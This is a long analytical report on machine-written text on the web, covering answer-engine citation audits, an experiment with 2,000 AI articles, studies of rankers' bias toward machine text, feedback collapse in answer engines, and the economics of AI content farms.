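Audits of search rankings are a poor guide to answer engines, because answer engines draw on different pages. According to *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of the research, one team found that 53% of the domains cited in Google's AI Overviews were missing from the top ten ordinary results, and 27% were missing from the top hundred. Another team compared the web addresses shown in Google's ordinary results, AI Overviews and Gemini across 11,500 searches. Any two of the three had only 11% to 18% of their combined addresses in common.

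For its June 2025 audit, Graphite turned about 1,000 of its search terms into questions for ChatGPT and Perplexity. Machine text made up 18% of the articles that each cited, compared with 14% in Google. After correcting for Surfer's errors, the shares were about 14% and 10%. Freshness may explain some of this difference. Seer Interactive's *Study: Content Recency's Impact on AI Visibility in 2026* found that 83% of Perplexity's citations went to content updated within two years. But an updated page isn't necessarily new, so the age calculation for Google can't be repeated here.

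*Synthetic Sources?*, by Allaham and Diakopoulos, is the broadest audit of citations. They typed 712 questions about politics, health and the environment into the web versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, which together cited 26,266 different pages. They extracted text from 19,154 of those pages, and the Pangram detector labelled about 16% of the extracted texts as machine-written.

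Machine text made up 27.8% of Copilot's sources, 14.7% of Gemini's, 9.4% of Perplexity's and 7.3% of ChatGPT's. The figures for ChatGPT and Perplexity are at most about half of Graphite's. This seems to be mainly because Graphite kept only articles and list articles, while Allaham and Diakopoulos included the encyclopedia entries, government pages and journal papers that answer engines often cite for questions about health or politics.

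Pangram probably missed some machine text. The researchers tested it on 105 articles from seven sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated articles, and it labelled 31.4% as human. If all 105 were machine-written, and if Pangram missed the same proportion of machine text on the cited pages, the true share would be about 23%. But nobody has confirmed who wrote those 105 articles, and the cited pages come from a much wider range of sites.

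Nearly all the machine-written sources came from sites that the engines seldom cite. The 25 most-cited domains received 23.8% of all citations but supplied only 2.9% of the machine-written sources. An engine that relied on a short list of well-known sites would therefore cite much less machine text, but it would have fewer sources for unusual questions.

### Two thousand machine articles on new sites

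Audits cover only pages that a search engine has already selected. SE Ranking, another company that sells search tools, instead published machine-written articles and tracked what happened to them. Khromova (2026) describes the experiment in *How AI-generated content performs in search*. In November 2024 the company bought 20 new domains, each for a different subject, and put 100 articles on each. It generated every article with one click in its own AI Writer, targeting a how-to query with little competition, and published it unedited. The sites had no images or internal links, and SE Ranking did not promote them.

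Google indexed 1,419 of the 2,000 pages, or 71%, within 36 days. Traffic grew for about two and a half months and then collapsed around 3 February 2025.

| Time since publication | Total impressions | Total clicks | Clicks per month since the previous count | Pages in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 days | 122,102 | 244 | about 200 | 28% |
| 2.5 months | 526,624 | 782 | about 410 | not given |
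| 6 months | 706,328 | 1,062 | 80 | 3% |
| 16 months | 1,092,079 | 1,381 | 32 | 20% after August 2025 |

The last figure comes from Search Engine Land's *How AI-generated content performs in Google Search*, an account by SE Ranking's marketing chief, Bogdan Babiak. Ten of the sites gained impressions when Google updated its spam systems in August 2025, but six soon lost the gain. After 16 months, 66.9% of the pages were still in the index. An early news report, PPC Land's *SE Ranking study shows AI content disappears from search after 3 months*, therefore overstated the decline by saying the articles had disappeared completely. They had mostly dropped to positions where hardly anyone looks.

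Over the 16 months, the articles received an average of 0.7 clicks each. In the invented kettle example, a six-cent article needed six visits to break even. At those prices, the articles would have earned back about a ninth of their cost, not counting the domains, so even very cheap text can lose money on a site that nobody links to.

The experiment can't show that machine authorship caused the collapse, because SE Ranking published no human-written articles on similar sites for comparison. New sites rank poorly in any case. *Is domain age a ranking factor?* (Deda, 2026), another SE Ranking study, found that domains less than two years old took only 2.03% of top ten results. The young domains that reached the top ten had a median of 85 links from other sites, while the experimental sites started with none.

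At first the machine articles did about as well as ordinary new pages. After 36 days, 18 of the 2,000 (0.9%) were in the top ten on desktop for their intended query. Stox found that 1.74% of new pages reach the top ten within a year, about 41% of them in the first month, so about 0.7% of new pages get there in their first month. The comparison favours the machine articles because SE Ranking had picked easy queries, but it gives no sign that Google recognised and rejected them at the start. The third-month results are harder to interpret without human articles on the same kind of site. The 2,000 articles were also much less independent than their number suggests, since one tool wrote them all and all 20 sites used the same design.

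A small follow-up suggests that search visibility depended more on the sites than on whether the text was machine-written. In March 2026 SE Ranking added new machine-written articles to eight of the sites, and impressions rose, mainly for the old articles, which were also machine-written. The business site went from 458 impressions in February to 7,750 in March. The company had only a couple of weeks of data, so the gain may not have lasted.

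SE Ranking also published six articles on its own established blog that the AI Writer drafted and its staff revised. They received more than 2,300 clicks in about a year, more than all 2,000 unedited articles combined received in 16 months, and three of the six were in the top ten at the end of July 2025. Khromova credits the editing and acknowledges that the blog's reputation may have helped. The six articles differed from the unedited ones in both editing and site, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

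### Why a lower rank does not prove a penalty

A ranking system that ignores authorship can still place machine text lower than human text. Suppose a search engine puts articles from established sites at position 6 on average and articles from new sites at position 14, whether a person or a machine wrote them. The established sites publish 90 human articles and 10 machine articles, and the new sites publish 50 of each. The human articles then have an average position of 8.9 and the machine articles 12.7. An audit would find a gap of almost four places even though the search engine doesn't penalize machine text.

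Deda found that top-ten domains at least 15 years old had a median of 10,875 links from other sites, 128 times the median for the youngest group. Visokay and colleagues found that machine text is most common on the sites with the fewest links. An audit would therefore have to compare articles on sites of similar age and with similar numbers of links, which neither Graphite nor Ahrefs did.

The share of articles in Google's results that Graphite classed as more than 90% machine text also varied by subject, from 4.5% for food to 14.1% for productivity. If competition is tougher in some subjects than in others, pooling them distorts the average rank. Graphite's paired test avoids this problem by comparing articles for the same search term. This makes it the best evidence in the Google audits that machine articles rank lower, although it still compares articles from different sites.

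A machine draft that someone has checked and largely rewritten will often pass as human, so the best machine-assisted articles end up in the human group, leaving the unimproved ones in the machine group. Graphite itself thinks edited drafts may do better in search. The audits may therefore be measuring the effect of a lack of editing as much as the effect of authorship.

None of this proves that Google has no penalty for machine text, and a flat slope wouldn't either. If a search engine did demote machine text, the machine articles that still reached the top twenty would tend to have more links or better content than the human articles around them, and their positions might look normal. The same doubt applies to Bing's near-tie. Of the machine-dominated sites in its results, 67.6% were at addresses that the Internet Archive had captured before 2023, so old links may have helped many of them.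 Google's written rules target pages mass-produced to manipulate rankings, whether people or machines wrote them, but the rules don't show how its software treats any particular page. To isolate the effect of authorship, researchers have to vary it while keeping everything else the same, which they have mostly done in the laboratory.

A publisher loses the same income whatever the reason for a low rank, but the reason affects what it does next. If Google ranked pages lower because a machine wrote them, a publisher could hire writers or try to disguise the text. If the pages rank low because they lack links, the publisher can buy an old domain that already has links and keep publishing the same machine articles, which would leave future training data no better.

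### Whether poor search results stopped the growth

Graphite suspects that machine articles levelled off at about half of new articles because publishers found that these articles did badly in search. If Graphite is right, ranking systems have already limited how much machine text reaches future datasets by discouraging publishers from posting it.

The explanation holds only if machine articles are unprofitable. When an article costs as little as in the kettle example, ranking a few places lower is not enough to make it unprofitable. SE Ranking's unedited articles on new sites averaged 0.7 clicks each, which suggests that such articles are unprofitable. The explanation is much less convincing for established sites, since the six edited drafts on SE Ranking's blog averaged nearly 400 clicks each.

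The timing of the plateau doesn't settle what caused it. Graphite's *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans*, the October 2025 version of the study, dated the start of the plateau to May 2024, while the Graphite study that replaced it dates it to early 2025. PC Gamer's *AI content now outnumbers human written articles on the internet* noted that growth had begun to slow by mid-2023. In the newer data, too, most of the growth came in the first year after ChatGPT's release, with much less in the second and hardly any since. New technologies often spread this way because the most willing users adopt them first and the rest hold out. Disappointed publishers could produce the same curve, since the SE Ranking sites failed within three months and many publishers could have had similar failures in 2023.

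In *DeGenTWeb*, He and colleagues found that the share of new sites dominated by machine text kept rising until mid-2025. It was 2.0% among sites that Common Crawl first captured in late 2022 and 25.0% among those first captured between January and June 2025. The rise continued for a year after the date at which Graphite first placed the plateau. If poor rankings were holding publishers back, these new sites should have been the first to stop appearing, since they have the fewest links. The share dipped after mid-2025, but the researchers suspect that their detector was missing text from newer models. It failed to recognise any of the 67 sites that they made with an updated AI website builder in September 2026.

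Saturation would also explain the plateau. By 2025, all the publishers who wanted to use machine text may have been doing so, while newspapers and personal bloggers kept writing for reasons unrelated to search. Or publishers may have switched from raw machine text to edited drafts that detectors classify as human, in which case machine involvement kept growing after the measured share stopped. It is less likely that the detector missed text from newer models, because Graphite used Pangram, which detected every page in a sample from the rebuilt website builder.

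The line could also be flat while output changed, because Graphite reports shares. A 50% share stays at 50% if human and machine articles both double or both halve, so it can't be used to test whether publishers held back on the number of machine articles. The sample also comes from Common Crawl. If human-written sites increasingly block its crawler, the machine share of what remains goes up, and a real decline in machine publishing could look like a plateau.

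These explanations could be tested with records from several hundred sites, showing how many human and machine articles each site published per month and how many search clicks each article received. If Graphite is right, sites whose machine articles lost traffic should have cut their machine output in the following months, while sites that kept their traffic, or that depend on newsletters and subscriptions, should not have. If saturation is the cause, machine output should have leveled off in both groups at about the same time. Google has the click data. Ahrefs has already matched impressions to detector scores for about 81,000 pages, so Ahrefs could start by checking whether the sites that lost impressions later published less.

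## How rankers treat machine text in controlled tests

Researchers test whether authorship alone affects rank by having a language model reword a human passage and then ranking both versions for the same query. Neither version has links, a domain or an age, so the ranker (the scoring program inside a ranking system) can score only the text. The result depends on the kind of ranker and, more than the first experiments suggested, on its training data.

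### Matching words and matching meanings

Word-matching rankers score a page by the query words it contains. The standard formula, BM25, adds up the following for every word in the query:

rarity × tf × (k + 1) / (tf + k × (1 − b + b × L))

Here tf is the number of times the word occurs on the page, L is the page's length divided by the average length, and k and b are constants, often 1.2 and 0.75. Rarity is ln((N − n + 0.5)/(n + 0.5)) for a word that occurs on n of N pages. In a collection of a million pages, a word found on 1,000 of them has a rarity of 6.9, and a word found on 100,000 has a rarity of 2.2. Each repetition of a word adds less to the score than the one before. On a page of average length, one occurrence multiplies the rarity by 1, three multiply it by 1.57, and the multiplier never exceeds 2.2. If someone searches for "white stuff in kettle", a page that uses only the term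 "limescale" scores nothing for "white stuff".

Neural rankers compare meanings instead. A neural network turns the query and each page into separate lists of several hundred numbers, called embeddings. A page's score is the dot product of its list and the query's, found by multiplying the lists number by number and adding the results. Developers train the network on queries paired with passages that people marked as relevant, so that those passages score higher than others. The pairs usually come from MS MARCO, a large collection of web search queries. A ranker trained this way can match "white stuff" to "limescale". Some search systems add a re-ranker, a slower neural model that processes the query and page together and reorders the top hundred or so results from a faster ranker.

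### The rewriting experiments

Dai, Zhou and colleagues ran the first experiments of this kind in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content* (2023) and coined the term "source bias" for a ranker's tendency to place machine text above human text of similar meaning. They gave Llama 2 the instruction "Please rewrite the following text" for every passage in SciFact (5,183 scientific abstracts) and NQ320K (109,739 Wikipedia passages). The model never saw the queries, so it couldn't tailor its wording to them.

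The table gives the percentage of queries for which each ranker put a correct passage first, by who wrote that passage.

| Ranker | SciFact, human | SciFact, machine | NQ320K, human | NQ320K, machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (words) | 26.7 | 21.0 | 7.2 | 6.1 |
| ANCE (neural) | 15.3 | 24.7 | 22.2 | 29.1 |
| TAS-B (neural) | 20.0 | 31.7 | 25.7 | 27.6 |
| Contriever (neural) | 24.0 | 31.0 | 25.9 | 32.5 |
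| BM25, then the re-ranker monoT5 | 19.7 | 39.7 | not tested | not tested |

BM25 favoured the human versions and the neural rankers favoured the machine versions. The re-ranker had the strongest preference of all, even though it worked from BM25's list. The machine versions were not simply better answers, since the rankers did about equally well when they searched only human passages or only machine passages. Annotators who didn't know the source also judged the two versions equally relevant in all 50 SciFact pairs they checked and in 98% of the 50 NQ320K pairs, though the annotators were the researchers and their colleagues.

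The neural rankers' preference for machine text mainly affects which of two near-identical passages comes first. Contriever's gap on SciFact shrinks from 7 points to less than 3 on a measure that covers the top five results, where both versions often appear. When ChatGPT did the rewriting, the neural rankers still favoured machine text, but BM25's preference for human text disappeared.

### Predictable text or training labels

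Dai and colleagues suggested that neural rankers find machine text easier to process because it is more predictable. Predictability is usually measured by perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log probability that a language model assigns to each token. If the model gives every token a probability of one in four, the perplexity is 4. Machine text has lower perplexity than human text because language models tend to pick likely words.

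The best evidence that rankers favor machine text because it is more predictable comes from *Perplexity Trap* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had Llama 2 rewrite passages at several temperatures, a setting that controls how often the model picks less likely words. Lower temperatures produced more predictable text, and the retrieval model ANCE gave that text higher relevance scores. The correlation between perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, and relevance score was stronger than −0.8 in all three collections. Because all the rewrites were machine text, a general preference for machine authorship can't explain the pattern.

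Their second test is weaker. They used the source of each passage to predict its perplexity, then used the predicted perplexity to explain its score. With only two sources, this amounts to dividing the average score gap between machine and human passages by the average perplexity gap. The estimated effect of perplexity therefore includes the effect of any other difference in wording between the two versions. Even so, only 10 of the 18 combinations of ranker and collection showed a significant effect in the expected direction.

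*Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (Xion and Nejdl, 2026) compared pairs of texts and found little sign that rankers give higher scores to the more predictable version. The version that was more predictable to the ranker's own network scored higher about half the time or less, and only 42.2% of the time for one Contriever model on SciFact. The method may have blurred the result, because it measured predictability by attaching a standard word-predicting layer to networks that later training had altered. But *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) also found only a faint link between predictability and score. Across 57.6 million query-passage pairs, perplexity had a correlation of between −0.02 and −0.03 with the ranker's score, which accounts for at most about a thousandth of the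 variation.

Both 2026 papers trace source bias to training on relevance labels. Huang and colleagues tested 13 neural rankers on 14 collections from *Cocktail*, a benchmark that pairs human passages with machine rewrites. The five rankers trained mainly on relevance labels favoured machine text in all 70 combinations. General-purpose embedding models showed no consistent preference. GTE favoured machine text in 13 collections, while BCE favoured human text in 12. Rankers trained without labels also showed mixed preferences.

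Next, the researchers trained three of the unlabelled rankers on MS MARCO. This training seems to pull rankers towards a mild preference for machine text from either side, which fits the figures better than the consistent shift towards machine text that the researchers describe. Of the 42 combinations, 34 moved towards machine text, and the eight that moved away from it had all started out favouring it. Xion and Nejdl's results have the same pattern. Five of their eight combinations moved towards machine text, and the other three had started with very large preferences for it, which training reduced.

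Rankers may favour machine text because it resembles the passages people mark as relevant. In MS MARCO, those passages are more predictable than the rest and use slightly rarer words, and machine rewrites differ from their originals in the same ways. A ranker that learns to recognise the kind of passage people mark will therefore also score machine text slightly higher. Huang and colleagues tested this by changing the passages that a ranker learns to score low. When they used passages that people had marked as relevant to other queries, style no longer separated the low-scoring examples from the relevant ones, and the preference for machine text fell to less than a quarter of its usual size. The ranker also became less accurate, which fits the earlier finding in *Cocktail* (2024) that better neural rankers tend to have more source bias.

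Rankers' preference for machine text is small on average. For the five rankers trained on labels, machine versions took 55% to 56% of the top five places, with higher places given more weight. A share of 50% would mean no preference. The preference could grow if search companies train rankers on machine text. When Xion and Nejdl trained Contriever on the human passages of NQ320K, it ranked the human version of the correct passage first for 41.7% of queries and the machine version first for 14.6%. When they trained it on the machine rewrites instead, it ranked the human version first for 22.1% and the machine version first for 36.7%.

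### When machines write the queries

One simple explanation for why BM25 ranks human text higher is that people wrote the queries. Machine rewrites replace common words with more formal ones, such as "important" with "significant" and "mostly" with "typically". If searchers use the common words, the rewrites match fewer query words.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, an earlier paper from the same group, put this in mathematical terms. They proved that a word-matching ranker gives its highest average scores when pages use words in the same proportions as queries do. The mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

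KL = the sum, over all words, of (share in queries) × ln(share in queries / share in pages)

Suppose people searching for repairs type "fix" 80% of the time and "repair" 20%. Human pages use the words in the same proportions, so their mismatch with the queries is 0. If machine pages use "fix" 40% of the time and "repair" 60%, their mismatch is 0.8 × ln 2 + 0.2 × ln(1/3), or about 0.33, and the machine pages rank lower on average. If a machine with the same habits writes the queries, the human pages rank lower instead.

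Researchers had GPT-4 rephrase the queries in eight collections and Llama 3 rewrite the documents. With human queries, BM25 ranked human text higher in all eight. With machine queries, human text's advantage shrank in every collection and reversed slightly in three. On a scale from −1 (all machine) to 1 (all human), it fell from 0.37 to 0.01 for a collection of forum questions and from 0.35 to 0.19 for MS MARCO. Answer engines often write their own search queries, so human pages may lose some of their advantage there even if the ranker only counts words.

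### Pages built to rank

Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, imitated a content farm that writes pages for particular searches. They took 1,000 queries with known answers from MS MARCO and collected ten pages for each from Google's results. GPT-5-nano, a small and cheap model, then wrote 20 more pages per query, each combining a random selection of the ten originals. The researchers prompted it to act as a search optimisation specialist and work in rare keywords from those originals. They added one synthetic page per query in each of 20 rounds, until these pages made up two-thirds of the pool. In each round, BM25 or a GPT-5-nano ranker chose the top ten pages, and another copy of GPT-5-nano answered the query from them.

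| Synthetic share of pool | Synthetic share of top ten, BM25 | Synthetic share of top ten, GPT-5-nano | Correct answers, BM25 | Correct answers, GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.2% | 68.4% |
| 33% | 42.9% | 45.1% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| 50% | 68.1% | 76.0% | 69.1% | 70.9% |
| 67% | 81.0% | 80.0% | 67.7% | 70.2% |

In the last round, a synthetic page had about a 40% chance of reaching the top ten under either ranker, compared with about 20% for an original. The researchers call this a collapse in source diversity. However, two of the ten places still went to originals. The researchers also counted only who wrote the pages, not how much their content differed.

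The synthetic pages ranked well largely because of how they were made. BM25 usually ranks human text higher for human queries, but here it gave higher ranks to pages that packed the best keywords from several originals into one article. A person merging the same ten pages could have produced the same result, though more slowly.

A second part of the experiment supports this reading. The researchers had GPT-5-nano write another set of pages without the originals, then replace facts in them with plausible errors. These pages made up two-thirds of the pool but only 19% of BM25's top ten and almost none of the GPT-5-nano ranker's. If machine authorship alone gave pages an advantage, they should have made up more than two-thirds of the top ten.

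Answer accuracy held steady because the synthetic pages repeated facts from the originals. Each synthetic page also merged several sources, which made it more likely to contain the right answer; 66.8% of them did, compared with 51.7% of the originals. Because the synthetic pages depended on the originals, the experiment can't show what would happen if the originals disappeared or if a question needed facts that nobody had published yet. But a publisher can use a cheap model to blend the leading pages into one that outranks them when ranking is based on text alone. If publishers do this, the web gains pages that add little information, and crawlers collect them along with the originals.

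### Answer engines that read their own answers

Yu and colleagues always built the synthetic pages from the same human originals. Feedback simulations instead add a model's output to the collection it reads from next. In an early example, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) repeatedly added machine-written answers to the collection that a question-answering system searched. The machine text came to outrank the human text, which gradually lost its place in the results. The paper's title, *Spiral of Silence*, comes from Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann's 1974 theory that people who think they are in the minority stop voicing their opinions.

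*RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, 2026), a study by two researchers at Graphite, tested how the variety of a model's answers changes when those answers are turned into articles and fed back to it as sources. The researchers started with pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited for 1,019 questions, such as who the best Twitch streamers are. A model answered each question ten times from those pages. The researchers then had the model expand one or more of its answers into articles, put the articles among the sources, and asked again. In one design, the new articles replaced all the sources at once. In another, they replaced one source per round. In the third and most realistic design, the articles joined a growing pool, from which a search tool picked the ten most relevant excerpts.

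Druck and Smith counted a question as collapsed when all ten answers listed exactly the same things or, for questions that didn't call for a list, when every pair of answers they checked was essentially the same. By the end, 79.6% of the 1,528 simulations had collapsed. In the design with a search tool, the rate was still between 74% and 83%, depending on the model version and the type of question. Without the new articles, the answers kept their normal variety.

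The winning answer depended largely on chance. In one simulation about the best video games, all ten first-round answers included *Half-Life*, but by the tenth round none did. When the researchers ran the streamer question nine times, different names remained each time.

Articles based on the model's own answers caused the collapse, rather than machine text in general. According to Graphite's *AI Search Collapse*, about 40% of the original sources in one set were machine-written, yet only 3% of those questions had collapsed at the start. The model cited 7.4% of the human originals, 9.4% of the machine-written ones and 38.9% of the articles based on its own answers. Those articles answered the question more directly, but even among sources with top marks for directness, relevance and organisation, the model cited 38.2% of the articles based on its answers and 13.3% of the others. Graphite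 couldn't tell whether the model favoured its own style or its own conclusions.

Real answer engines rarely face such a closed loop. The simulations added no new pages by humans or other models, and every new article answered the exact question the model would get next. But companies already publish pages designed for chatbots to cite, according to Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content*, so the loop could form sooner for product recommendations than for other subjects.

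*Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* found that three models, when told who had written each source, could instead favour sources labelled as human. Web pages seldom carry such labels, and nothing forces a publisher to label them truthfully.

### Why Google's results look different

The experiments hold constant nearly everything that separates machine pages from human ones on the real web. This may explain why their results seem to conflict with the audits of Google, where machine articles are scarce and tend to rank below human ones. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Position* that search engines combine keywords with signals such as links, content quality and user engagement. Live systems also use a site's reputation and filter out spam. A machine article on a new site may lose far more from having no links than it gains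 from its wording.

The preference measured in the laboratory is also too small for the audits to detect. Page age alone suggests that a search engine that ignored authorship would have shown about 9% machine text in mid-2025. If Google's ranker had the average 55-to-45 preference for machine text that Huang and colleagues measured in 2026, the odds of seeing a machine page would rise by a factor of 1.22 (55/45), and the share would rise from 9% to about 11%. Graphite's corrected figure was 10%, with a margin of error that easily covers both. The audits therefore can't rule out source bias in Google's ranker, and the experiments don't imply that machine text should dominate its results.

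Source bias should have the most influence where a system relies almost entirely on text, as an answer engine may in its final ranking of pages. In the typical design that Wen and colleagues describe, the engine first finds candidate pages by keyword, then orders them by how close their embeddings are to the query's. Links may help a page become a candidate, but if the engine orders the candidates by embeddings alone, a small preference for machine wording can decide which pages the model reads.

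## Who publishes machine text for money

Machine text makes pages so cheap that a publisher can lose money on nearly all of them and still profit overall.

### The break-even rule

As in the kettle example, a page pays for itself when:

expected visits × revenue per visit > cost of the page

That example assumed an invented income of one cent per visit, or $10 per thousand. Estimates from DoubleVerify, a company that checks where advertisers' ads appear, suggest this is the right order of magnitude. Digiday's *AI ‘girlfriend ads’ are fueling a new wave of MFA sites* reports that DoubleVerify found a group of ad-heavy networks drew over 2 million visits a month in early 2026, and estimated that one such network could earn in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. If one network earned $200,000 from 24 million visits a year, it would make about $8 per thousand.

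If each visit earns one cent, a human-written article that costs $200 needs 20,000 visits to break even, and a machine-written page that costs five cents needs five. Suppose a content farm spends $200 on 4,000 machine-written pages, and one page in 500 draws 5,000 visits while the rest get none. The eight successful pages earn $400, twice the cost of all 4,000. The farm would still break even with one success in a thousand. A publisher paying $200 an article would lose money with the same traffic, because even a successful article would earn only $50.

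Publishing in volume also makes the income steadier. If one page in 500 succeeds on average, a publisher with 500 pages has a 37% chance that none will succeed, while a publisher with 4,000 pages has a chance of about 1 in 3,000. This assumes that pages succeed or fail independently, which pages on the same site often don't. SE Ranking's unedited articles, for example, lost most of their traffic at about the same time.

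A farm can reduce that risk by spreading its pages over many domains, but it has to pay to set up each one. A reporter at the technology news site 404 Media paid $365.63 for an automated news site that rewrote other outlets' stories with ChatGPT and published 53 articles in one day. If each visit earned one cent, the site would need about 36,600 visits to cover that price.

Publishers can also earn more per visit by showing more ads. Nagornov, Geles and Bader (2026), in *DV Exclusive*, describe AutoBait, a network of more than 200 sites that DoubleVerify uncovered. Its operators had left their prompts exposed in the sites' code. They had instructed a language model to write slideshows that put the most shocking points first, with headlines such as "A mole with a funny shape". Each slide cost four cents to generate and could carry eight ad banners. The longest articles had 56 slides, so they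 cost $2.24 each and had room for 448 ads. At an invented price of a dollar per thousand ads shown, five people who clicked through to the end would cover that cost.

### A few large sites and many small ones

French audience data suggest that readers of machine-written news are concentrated on a few sites. *Mesurer l'impact des Sites Gen IA* (Krug and Manach, 2025) uses browsing records from the 20,000-person panel of Médiamétrie, a French audience measurement company. It covers 251 of the 8,900 sites that the technology news outlet Next had identified as wholly or partly machine-written. All 251 had been among the thousand sites that Google Discover, a feed of suggested articles on phones, recommended most.

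In October 2025, these sites reached 15.7 million people, about a quarter of the French population. Of the sites panel members visited, 87% had fewer than 250,000 visitors a month and 3% had more than two million. The largest publisher reached 7.3 million people across its sites. Panel members had been on a Google page just before 77% of their visits, though the data don't show whether they had clicked a link there.

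The sites had about 1.7 million visitors on an average day. At one cent per visitor, that comes to roughly $17,000 a day, shared among as many as 85 publishers. Waugh (2025) reports in *Journalist says 4,000 fake AI news websites created to game Google algorithms* that Jean-Marc Manach, the journalist who compiled Next's list, believes at least two site owners have become millionaires. Google told Waugh that it keeps the vast majority of mass-produced, low-quality content out of Discover. The French figures are consistent with this, since the 251 sites were only about 3% of those on Next's list. But a filter that stops nearly all such sites can still leave a large audience for the rest, and at these costs a publisher can afford to keep trying.

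### Classifying a site from 15 pages

Manach started from suspicious sites that turned up in his news alerts, so his list can't show how common such sites are on the web as a whole. *DeGenTWeb*, the study that also audited Bing, estimated this by classifying a random sample of sites from Common Crawl. The researchers extracted the main text of each page and discarded pages that were too short, contained little ordinary prose or mostly repeated other pages on the site. They then ran the detector Binoculars on 15 of the remaining pages per site. A simple classifier used nine percentiles of each site's scores, from the 10th to the 90th, to decide whether its prose was mostly machine text.

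Checking several pages per site helps because a detector's correct results on single pages tend to outnumber its mistakes. The researchers tested the method on human-written sites from 2014 and on copies of such sites in which a language model had replaced the main text. They repeated the test 30 times with different sites. In nine out of ten runs, the method wrongly flagged no more than 0.12% of the human sites and missed no more than 1.5% of the machine-written ones. With one page per site, it missed up to 15.2%.

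The method classed 8,526 of the 117,069 sites captured since 2020 as machine-dominated. If recent human-written sites are like those of 2014, only about 130 of the 8,526 should be mistakes. For January to July 2026, the machine-dominated share was 20.9%. The researchers dated each site by the earliest capture among its sampled pages, so the sites in that period were probably new, and the 20.9% is closer to the share among new sites than the share among all existing sites.

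The 2026 figure rests on about 2,800 sites, which gives a sampling error of roughly ±1.5 percentage points. Newer language models are a bigger problem, because all the test sites the researchers made with GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 passed as human, so the true share is probably higher than 20.9%. Pangram's detector recognised the newer text it was tried on, but running it on 100,000 sites would have cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars.

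As in the Bing audit, most small sites are missing, because only 9% of the roughly 1.3 million sites the researchers started with had 15 usable pages. A plumber's five-page site isn't in the data, though it might be if it had a blog.

### Plumbers, shops and content farms

He and Govindan found a clear financial motive on 79.6% of the machine-dominated sites in their Common Crawl sample, compared with 59.9% of the others. They counted a site if it sold something, existed to earn commissions or search traffic, or carried ads or affiliate links (links that pay the site when a reader buys). The measure therefore includes ordinary businesses, such as plumbing firms, as well as content farms. The table shows the kinds of site they found in the Common Crawl and Bing samples combined, as classified by a language model.

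| Kind of site | Machine-dominated sites | Other sites |
|---|---|---|
| Service business | 36% | 29% |
| News, blogs and other editorial | 29% | 23% |
| Online shop | 14% | 10% |
| Affiliate | 10% | 6% |
| Online software | 3% | 3% |
| Personal or organisational | 2% | 20% |
| Other | 6% | 8% |

Most of the gap in financial motive between machine-dominated sites and other sites seems to come from personal and organisational sites, which are rarely machine-dominated. If none of those sites had a financial motive, leaving them out would shrink the gap from 20 points to about six. The gap therefore probably exists mainly because people who publish for reasons other than money still mostly write their own text. In the Bing sample, machine-dominated sites and other sites were about equally likely to have a financial motive.

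Service businesses are the largest group, and many are small firms such as heating contractors, restoration companies and clinics. Their economics differ from a content farm's. If a plumber makes $200 on a job, a $200 article has to bring in one customer to break even, while five-cent pages break even if one in 4,000 does. Such a firm has little reason to stop publishing even if its articles rank poorly. This may help explain why Visokay and colleagues found machine text still spreading on small businesses' sites after the machine-written share of new articles had levelled off in Graphite's data.

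Among sites that rely on advertising, the machine-dominated ones tend to use the networks that are easiest to join. Google's AdSense appeared on 16.9% of machine-dominated sites and 12.1% of the others. Ezoic, another entry-level service, appeared on 2.4% and 0.9%. Raptive, Mediavine and two other networks that are more selective or use more advanced auctions were less common on machine-dominated sites, at 3.7% compared with 6.3% on the others.

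Only 3.1% of machine-dominated sites had links for subscriptions or donations, compared with 8.6% of other sites, and the gap hardly changes after adjusting for the mix of businesses in each group. A site without subscribers has to find new visitors every day, mostly through search engines and feeds. A drop in ranking can therefore cut its income much faster than that of a newsletter or a newspaper with subscribers.

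### Shared owners and bought names

Some of the sites share an owner. Each AdSense account has an ID that shows who receives the money, and 17.3% of the machine-dominated sites with an ID shared it with another site in the study, about twice the rate for other sites. The largest group was 18 sites about recipes, homes and lifestyle, with over 290,000 posts between them. Each site covered one narrow subject, such as eggs, and credited every article to one invented author with a machine-made portrait. At five cents a post, the group would have cost about $14,500 to write and would need 1.45 million visits to earn that back, an average of five per post. He and Govindan count this owner as 18 sites, but a crawler could find more than 290,000 pages there.

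Another group of 32 sites carried no ads. Their code was identical, and they all linked to sites in SAPE, a Russian network where site owners buy links to improve their search rankings. Waugh describes the same business among the French sites. The link buyer provides the income, so a page can cover its costs without any readers as long as search engines count its links. Such links could also raise a site's quota at Common Crawl.

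Other publishers buy sites that already have links and readers. *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) reports that Brown Brothers Media bought established publications on subjects such as space travel and parenting and filled them with thousands of machine-written articles a month. In 2025 the company said its network had passed 50 million page views a month, which outsiders can't easily check. *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) reported on 30 September that Brown Brothers Media had stopped publishing, at least temporarily, within two weeks of the investigation.

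He and Govindan found that, of the machine-dominated sites in Bing's results that had been online before 2023, about a third used domain names that had been parked, nearly empty or abandoned. HackySackGame.com, for instance, went from a placeholder page to injury advice. The other two-thirds were already active before ChatGPT, and many of them switched to machine text and began to publish more. Among sites with enough archived pages to compare, the machine-dominated ones typically had 2.3 times as many new pages captured after ChatGPT's release as before, while the number at the other sites fell by about 30%.

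### What advertising data measure

Advertising records suggest that this business grew quickly during 2026. Monthly ad requests, which pages send when they have ad space to fill, rose on "slop" sites from 184 million in January to 834 million in September, according to DoubleVerify data in the Axios report *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026). The report defines slop sites as "domains with low-quality AI-generated content", which leaves DoubleVerify to judge what counts as low quality.

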